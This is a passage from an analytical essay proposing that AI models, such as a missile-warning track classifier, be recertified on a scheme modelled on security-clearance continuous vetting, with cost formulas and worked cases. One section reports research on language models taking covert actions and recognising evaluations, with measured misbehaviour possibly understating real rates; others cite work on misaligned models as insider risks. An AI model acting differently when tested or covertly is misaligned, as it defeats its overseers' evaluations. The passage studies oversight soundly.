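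A made-up example shows how much that omission could matter. Suppose 100 cleared people develop serious problems, which leave a record in 80 cases. Automated checks find those 80 people at once but never find the other 20, who stay in their jobs for 15 more years. Reinvestigation every five years finds all 80 and 10 of the other 20, after an average of two and a half years.

| System | Undetected years, 80 problems with a record | Undetected years, 20 problems without one | Total |
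|---|---|---|---|
| Reinvestigation alone | 200 | 175 | 375 |
| Record checks alone | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Both | 0 | 175 | 175 |

Record checks do better than reinvestigation here, and using both is much better than using either alone, ignoring cost. If reinvestigation found all 20 of the problems without a record, it would do better on its own than the checks, with a total of 250 years, even though the checks are faster for every problem they can find. The official figures don't show which assumption is closer to the truth, because nobody has published the share of problems each method misses.

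Continuous vetting has had little independent evaluation. GAO put the clearance process on its list of high-risk programs in 2018, partly because the process lacked performance measures. In mid-2024, Biometric Update's *DHS's personnel vetting, clearance process still plagued by problems* counted ten people with Top Secret clearances who had been arrested or convicted for espionage since 2023, and could not establish whether continuous vetting had flagged any of them. Congress had recently repealed a requirement that inspectors general assess how well their agencies' enhanced vetting programs worked.

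### What the checks could have seen of Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira maintained computers for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He received his Top Secret clearance in June 2021 and was posting classified information to a Discord chat group by February 2022. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and he later pleaded guilty.

The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) lists four occasions on which members of his unit noticed something wrong:

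- In July or August 2022, someone saw him viewing intelligence on top-secret sites.
- In September, a colleague saw him copying information onto a note. He was told to shred it, but nobody checked that he had.
- In October, he asked unusually detailed questions at a briefing and seemed to know things he had no need to know.
- In January 2023, after two orders to stop, he was viewing intelligence again.

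The unit told security officials only a much milder version of these events. Three people understood their duty to report and deliberately did not, and some members feared that security officials would "overreact". The inspector general concluded that proper reports could have shortened the leak by several months. According to Stars and Stripes (2023), investigators found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was disclosing anything.

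None of these four incidents would appear in a credit, criminal, travel or public record. The automated checks should have been running throughout the leak, but they don't cover what a person reads at work. Logs of computer use might have revealed it, but the unit had no controls to monitor print jobs, and the night shift often worked unsupervised.

The case doesn't support periodic reinvestigation either. His first review would have been due in 2026, three years after his arrest. Even a yearly review would have failed, because in June 2022 he was already leaking but his colleagues hadn't noticed anything, and by June 2023 he was in custody. A review every six months would have reached his unit in December 2022, after three of the incidents, but it would have worked only if his colleagues had told an investigator what they were keeping from their own security office.

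Colleagues' observations were therefore the best source of evidence, but they did not reach someone who could act. A hospital may have the same problem if nurses learn to ignore a model's odd outputs without reporting them. Interviews with users during a full revalidation could reveal this, because the interviewer asks everyone, so nobody has to decide whether a complaint is serious enough to make.

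### Why retesting a model costs less

Every reinvestigation takes an investigator's time and covers only one person. A model is easier to examine because testers can use a copy without interrupting anyone's work, and some results apply to every hospital that runs the same version. Running a stored test set of 10,000 cases takes about 17 minutes if each case takes a tenth of a second.

Rerunning a frozen model on the same cases and equipment is the easiest test, but also the least informative. The answers should be the same however much the patients have changed. A different answer would mean that a file, chip or preprocessing step had changed. To find out whether the model still works for its current patients, the hospital needs new cases with new labels.

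| Part of a full revalidation | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the stored tests | Changes in the model or its platform | Minutes of computing |
| Label fresh cases | Changes in patients or outcomes, including in rare groups | Specialists' time |
| Repeat the field trial | Changes in how staff use the model | Months of organization |

If the hospital wants 820 fresh labels for each of five patient groups, the 4,100 labels will take about 137 hours at two minutes a case, or roughly $20,000 at $150 an hour. The hospital can afford that for one important model, but not every month for dozens. A field trial costs more, and realistic new attacks for testing a warning system may be impossible to obtain. The shortage of investigators is a poor reason to stop rerunning stored tests, but a hospital can face a similar shortage of specialists to label new cases.

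### Models that recognize a test

Another objection is that a test measures how a system behaves when it is being tested. Ames prepared for questions about his house by having a notarized letter drawn up that described the money for it as a gift from his mother-in-law. Software can also behave differently under test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

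With language models, this can happen without anyone intending it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, looked for covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user. After anti-scheming training, OpenAI's o3 model took such actions in 0.4 percent of tests, down from 13 percent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation. When the researchers altered that reasoning, models acted covertly less often if it treated the situation as a test and more often if it didn't. The researchers could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement.

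A simple calculation shows the possible effect on a certificate. If a model recognizes a share r of the tests and never misbehaves when it does, then

Misbehavior rate when unaware = measured rate / (1 − r)

If the measured rate is 0.4 percent, the rate in unrecognized situations is 2 percent when r is 80 percent and 8 percent when r is 95 percent. The model's written reasoning gives only a rough estimate of r, because a model may recognize a test without saying so.

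This objection hardly affects a classifier of retinal photographs, because nothing would lead it to treat a test image differently from a patient's. For language models, it strengthens the case for monitoring real use instead of relying on scheduled tests alone. But monitoring isn't sufficient either, because a model may behave well for years until it meets a rare situation that only a test would have created sooner. Testers can make tests harder to recognize by building cases from real requests and mixing them into ordinary traffic. They can also compare how the model behaves in tests and in use, and treat a large difference as a failure in itself.

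### How often to retest

A test interval should balance the cost of testing against the harm from unnoticed failures. Let c be the cost of one full revalidation, λ the number of unnoticed failures a year, and h the harm each failure does per year. If the hospital tests every T years, it spends c / T a year. As with proof tests, a failure lasts for half the interval on average, so the expected harm is λhT / 2 a year.

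Total yearly cost = c / T + λhT / 2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2c / λh)

Suppose a revalidation costs $20,000, a hidden failure occurs once every two years, and each failure causes $500,000 of harm a year until it is detected. The best interval between revalidations is then 0.4 years, or about five months. At that interval, testing and undetected failures each cost $50,000 a year.

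λ should include only failures that the monitors miss and the test would find, so the formula can show how much the interval lengthens when monitoring improves.

| Share of these failures that a new monitor finds at once | Hidden failures left per year | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 5 months |
| 80% | 0.1 | 11 months |
| 95% | 0.025 | 21 months |
| 99% | 0.005 | 4 years |

A monitor that finds 99 percent of the failures lets the hospital retest about a tenth as often, but retesting is still worthwhile unless the hospital will soon replace the model. A single retest, halfway through the model's remaining life, is worthwhile only if that remaining life is longer than about 1.4 times T. If T is four years, a model due for replacement in five years needs no scheduled retest on these figures.

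Nobody knows λ or h well, which weakens the formula. By the rule of three, five yearly tests that find no hidden failures show only that λ is probably below 0.6 a year. With the same costs as before, the formula could then give any interval from about four months upward. Pooling results from 50 similar models would help only if they fail for similar reasons.

Moderate errors in λ have little effect on the total cost because the interval depends on the square root of λ. If λ is wrong by a factor of 4, the interval is wrong by a factor of 2 and the total cost is only 25 percent above the minimum. If the interval is wrong by a factor of 10, the total cost is about five times the minimum.

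Errors of that size are likely when the harm is rare and extreme. Suppose a reinvestigation costs $5,000, one cleared person in 100,000 starts spying each year, and the review finds half of them. If a spy does $100 million of damage a year, the best interval is about four and a half years, close to the old schedule for Top Secret clearances. If the damage is $10 million a year, the best interval is 14 years. For a missile-warning classifier, h includes the chance of an attack in a given year. Experts whose estimates of that chance differ by a factor of 1,000 would get intervals that differ by a factor of about 32, for example one week versus seven months.

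## A recertification scheme modelled on continuous vetting

A scheme for renewing approvals needs more than a retest date. Someone also has to register the model, investigate any alarms, decide what they mean and keep the work going in the meantime. Continuous vetting has a step for each of these tasks. At least two papers have already suggested applying ideas from personnel security to AI.

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) start from insider risk, the harm that a trusted person can do with legitimate access. They separate safeguards applied before an organization trusts someone, such as screening, from those applied afterwards, such as monitoring. A model card, the developer's summary of a model's purpose and test results, could serve as its CV, and a public institute could keep something like a criminal record for AI systems. They find no direct AI equivalent for debts or suspicious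 travel. They admit that many personnel security practices have little empirical support, a weakness that any scheme copied from those practices would share.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, come closer to continuous vetting. They urge the US government to adapt Trusted Workforce 2.0 and the adjudicative guidelines to models that work on classified networks. Officials would define disqualifying behavior and monitor each model throughout its use. If a model showed such behavior, they would revoke its access and review the case. The paper is about models that leak information or commit sabotage, not models that become less accurate.

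Under other proposals, approval can also lapse. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) would allow suspension or revocation after a serious incident or a change beyond the approved scope. *ARC* (2026) ties a robot's authorization to current performance data. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) attaches an expiry date to each piece of evidence and lists the components the evidence depends on, but says nobody has yet validated the method empirically.

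Neither insider-risk paper maps each step of vetting to a step in recertifying a model that may lose accuracy. The mapping below is therefore a new and untested proposal, and the numbers and time limits in the example are invented.

### The mapping, applied to a warning center

Suppose a warning center receives 500 sensor tracks an hour. A track is the path that software builds by linking successive detections of one object. A classifier puts the few tracks that might belong to missiles into a priority queue for analysts and the rest into a routine queue. The classifier can't discard a track or issue a warning.

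| Continuous vetting | Recertification of a model | At the warning center |
|---|---|---|
| Initial investigation | First validation | 600 test attacks and a month of ordinary tracks |
| Enrollment | Registration of one exact version and its conditions of use | Weights, sensor software, alarm threshold, permissions and staffing |
| Record checks | Monitors | Daily comparison of each sensor's tracks with older ones; analysts recheck 50 routine tracks a shift |
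| Alert validation and triage | Check of the data feed, then of the possible harm | The engineer on duty |
| Adjudication | Decision by a named authority | A certifying officer who neither buys nor runs the classifier |
| Suspension of access | Fallback to an earlier version, fixed rules or people | The duty officer can switch at once; only the certifying officer can switch back |
| Self-reporting | Duty to declare changes | The vendor and the sensor crews give 30 days' notice |
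| Five-year questionnaire | Restated assumptions | A form every two years on sensors, staffing and use |

ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) require agencies to enroll people in continuous vetting as soon as the agency records a favorable decision, and to name whoever will manage the alerts. Registration enrolls a model at the same point and records who will manage its alerts. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that an evaluation of one version needs reassessment when the developer releases another, so each registration has to cover one version in one setting.

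### Who can suspend the classifier, and what replaces it

In personnel cases, one office can suspend access while another decides eligibility. DCPAS's *Indefinite Suspension for Security Clearance Cases* (2024), a set of Defense Department slides, describes how a command cuts off an employee's access to classified information after the adjudicators send a letter of intent. The supervisor can then suspend the employee from work until the adjudicators decide. Under an Energy Department rule, which FindLaw reproduces, a manager who suspends someone's access has 10 calendar days to propose an administrative review, unless the responsible director grants an extension.

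The warning center can use the same division of authority. The duty officer is there at night and can act within minutes but may know little about the model, while the certifying officer has time to study the evidence. A 10-day limit on the final decision keeps a temporary arrangement from becoming permanent.

There are three possible fallbacks:

- **The previous version** is quick to restore, but it may have the same fault, or may not work with a new sensor.
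- **Fixed rules** on speed, height and launch area are easy to check, but they send 150 tracks an hour to the analysts. At a minute each, that takes up most of the time of the three analysts on duty.
- **People alone** would need nine analysts on every shift to look at all 500 tracks.

Whether to switch depends on how good the fallback is. Let q be the probability that the alarm reflects a real fault. The classifier misses a share m₀ of attacks when it is sound and m₁ when it is faulty, and the fallback misses a share m_f. Switching reduces the expected number of missed attacks if

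q > (m_f − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

If a sound classifier misses 1 percent of attacks, a faulty one 20 percent and the fixed rules 4 percent, the duty officer should switch to the rules when q, the probability that the classifier is faulty, is above about 16 percent. An unexplained drift alarm that is right only once in 90 times doesn't justify a switch, but an alarm just after an equipment change may. If the rules missed 25 percent of attacks, switching wouldn't help even if the classifier were certain to be faulty. The center therefore has to test its fallback rules as carefully as the model before certification.

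These limits would apply in the three cases that follow.

| Case | First response | Final decision | Use in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift alarm after a sensor upgrade | Duty officer, within 15 minutes | Certifying officer, within 10 days | Continues for all other sensors |
| Vendor update | None needed | Certifying officer, within 30 days | The old version stays in use |
| Two years without an alarm | Review begins 90 days before the certificate expires | Certifying officer, by the expiry date | Continues until that date |

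### A drift alarm after a sensor upgrade

At two in the morning, a monitor shows that tracks from one radar contain twice as many detections as they did the week before. The engineer on duty confirms that the data feed is intact, then learns that a maintenance crew installed new radar software the previous evening without declaring it. A real fault is now much more likely, so the duty officer sends that radar's tracks through the fixed rules. The classifier continues to sort tracks from the other sensors.

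The next day, engineers decide which evidence the upgrade affects. Srivastava proposes a default table based on the size of a change and how much each piece of evidence depends on the changed part. After a minor change, engineers would retest evidence that depends critically on that part, review evidence for which it is relevant, and do nothing about evidence that depends on it only slightly. The center would have to repeat its detection tests for this radar, but not its tests of how analysts read the display. Evidence that lists no dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch, which gives developers a reason to keep the list complete.

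The engineers then replay the raw radar signals from the 600 test attacks through the new software. The classifier used to miss 6 of them and now misses 30. The certificate requires a miss rate below 3 percent, including the margin of error, so the classifier fails. Its 5 percent miss rate is also worse than that of the fixed rules. The engineers write a converter that restores the old track format, and misses fall to 7. The 95 percent upper limit on the miss rate is then about 2.2 percent, which meets the requirement.

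On the eighth day, the certifying officer approves the classifier for the upgraded radar, with the converter as part of the registered version. The officer also records that the maintenance crew failed to give notice. If the crew had given notice, the center could have run the same test before the upgrade, and nobody would have needed the fallback.

### A vendor update with better average accuracy

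The vendor declares a new version that raises accuracy on ordinary tracks from 97 to 98 percent. At 12,000 tracks, that would mean 120 fewer errors a day. The old version still meets the terms of its certificate, so there is no need to rush.

The center runs the new version silently beside the old one for two weeks to see how many tracks the new one would send to the analysts. The center uses its test attacks to compare the attacks each version misses.

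| Test attacks | Missed by the old version | Missed by the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 550 launched from land | 5 | 5 |
| 50 launched from the sea | 1 | 10 |
| All 600 | 6 | 15 |

The new version's overall miss rate of 2.5 percent looks acceptable, but with the margin of error it could be as high as 3.8 percent. More worryingly, it misses a fifth of the attacks from the sea. The certifying officer refuses to replace the old version.

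The officer could instead approve the new version only for tracks that begin over land, much as adjudicators can let someone keep a clearance under conditions. The center would gain most of the improvement, but it would have to register and monitor two versions. It would also need to test what happens when a sensor first detects a missile after the missile has crossed the coast, since the wrong version might then sort the track.

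Vendors may object that such reviews are too slow. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on defense software, warns that a system recertified from scratch after every patch can't keep pace with weekly updates. The paper describes a tool that produces a new, time-stamped assurance record with each patch. At a tenth of a second each, the 600 test attacks take a minute, so the center could run them every week. The two-week silent trial is harder to shorten, so the center could reserve it for larger updates, but it should still run the attack tests on small ones. Martin and Mercer note that new risks can develop in a deployed system if an upgrade receives less scrutiny than the original.

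### Two years without an alarm

If the monitors produce no signal for two years, the classifier may be working well, the monitors may have failed, or the kind of track that would expose a fault may never have appeared. Srivastava would treat the absence of a signal from an unmonitored source as unresolved, never as evidence of safety.

The review therefore starts with the monitors. Engineers feed altered tracks into each one and find that the monitor for one satellite raises no alarm. Its data link broke 14 months earlier, so the lack of alarms since then is not evidence that nothing was wrong. They repair the link and run the stored tracks through the monitor. They then test the classifier on the original 600 attacks and on 100 new ones, including missile types that other countries have introduced since the last review.

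Restating the assumptions reveals a different problem. Analysts now recheck five routine tracks a shift, instead of the 50 assumed in the certificate, because the classifier has seemed so dependable. No monitor measured the number of rechecks. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) defends the regular questionnaire for cleared contractors partly on similar grounds, saying that current information from the person makes both automated and time-based checks more effective.

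If the classifier passes the tests, the certifying officer might renew its certificate for six months, on condition that the analysts return to 50 checks a shift. If the review isn't finished by the expiry date, the classifier should stay in use only if the officer's superior signs an extension of at most 30 days, during which the fixed rules would run alongside it.

Two years is long compared with Srivastava's illustrative limits for the most serious risks, which are 90 days, or 180 if the safeguards have passed their tests, the evidence is current and detection is fast. A center that had estimated its costs and failure rates might also choose an interval shorter than two years.

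DCSA now counts the five years from a contractor's last questionnaire, whereas it used to count from enrollment in continuous vetting. A center should likewise count the interval from the last time someone restated the assumptions. If every new version restarted the interval, a vendor that released monthly updates would never face the review.

### One fault in every copy

An alert about one employee's debts is almost no evidence about their colleagues, but copies of a model have the same weights, so a fault in one is usually a fault in all of them.

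If five analysts each miss 5 percent of difficult tracks and their mistakes are independent, all five would miss the same track about three times in 10 million. Five copies of a classifier that misses 5 percent, given the same track, would all miss it 5 percent of the time. Repeating the same tests on extra copies also adds no evidence, so five centers that each run the same 600 test attacks have the evidence of 600 tests, not 3,000.

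Personnel vetting has a partial precedent for sharing alerts. When someone works for several agencies at once, for example as a civilian employee of one and a contractor for another, ODNI requires one agency to take primary responsibility and to notify the others of any alert and of what investigators find. Those notices all concern one person, whereas a model version may run at many centers. The registry would have to list every such center, and the officer responsible for the version would have to warn all of them.

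The recipients then need to know whether the fault came from the model or from local conditions. The weakness against sea launches affects every center that uses the same weights, while the problem with longer tracks affects only centers that have installed the new radar software. Each center therefore needs its own officer for local conditions, as well as a common authority for the model version. That authority should warn the other centers before it has determined the cause, because a center can check its radar software in minutes.

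### When suspension stops all the work

An agency with 5,000 analysts loses 0.02 percent of its capacity when it suspends one. If five warning centers suspend the same classifier, all of them lose automated sorting at once. To look at every track by hand, each center would need six more analysts on every shift, or 30 per shift across the five, and none could borrow staff from the others.

Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. That may be fair about the damage a trusted insider could do, but removing a model can be more disruptive than removing a person. A commander who would lose a whole function by suspending a model may hesitate even when the evidence is strong, so the power to suspend could go unused.

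Regular drills would make the fallback more credible. Each center could spend one shift every three months working from its fixed rules, while engineers inject test tracks to measure how many the analysts miss. If the fallback fails, the certifying officer should withhold renewal until the center has a better one. Where the fault is moderate, the centers could switch to their fixed rules one at a time, starting with the center where the fault appeared.

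Another option is to run a different model at one or two centers. That costs more and helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Srivastava would assume that a safeguard and its backup can fail together until someone has tested them while both are impaired.

### A model that doesn't report on itself

Unlike a cleared employee, a classifier has no duty or reason to report its own problems, and it can't detect that its radar has changed. Lawfare similarly observes that AI models don't betray their users for money, ideology or ego.

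Language models can describe their own work, but the description may be wrong, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. Martin and Mercer caution that a model's step-by-step explanation may not show how it reached its answer. They suggest using models from different vendors to check each other, much as colleagues notice each other's odd behavior. A track classifier could at least display the detections behind each rating, so that analysts can check them before acting on the rating.

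The vendor, the sensor crews and the analysts therefore have the duty to report, and the scheme can give them reasons to do so. If the vendor declares a change in time, the old version stays in use and contract payments continue during the review. If a checksum reveals an undeclared change, the center switches to the fallback at once and payments stop. Analysts need a confidential way to report strange results, as employees have in well-run personnel programs. The center should also protect a maintenance crew that admits an undeclared upgrade the next morning, because punishment would discourage other crews from reporting theirs.
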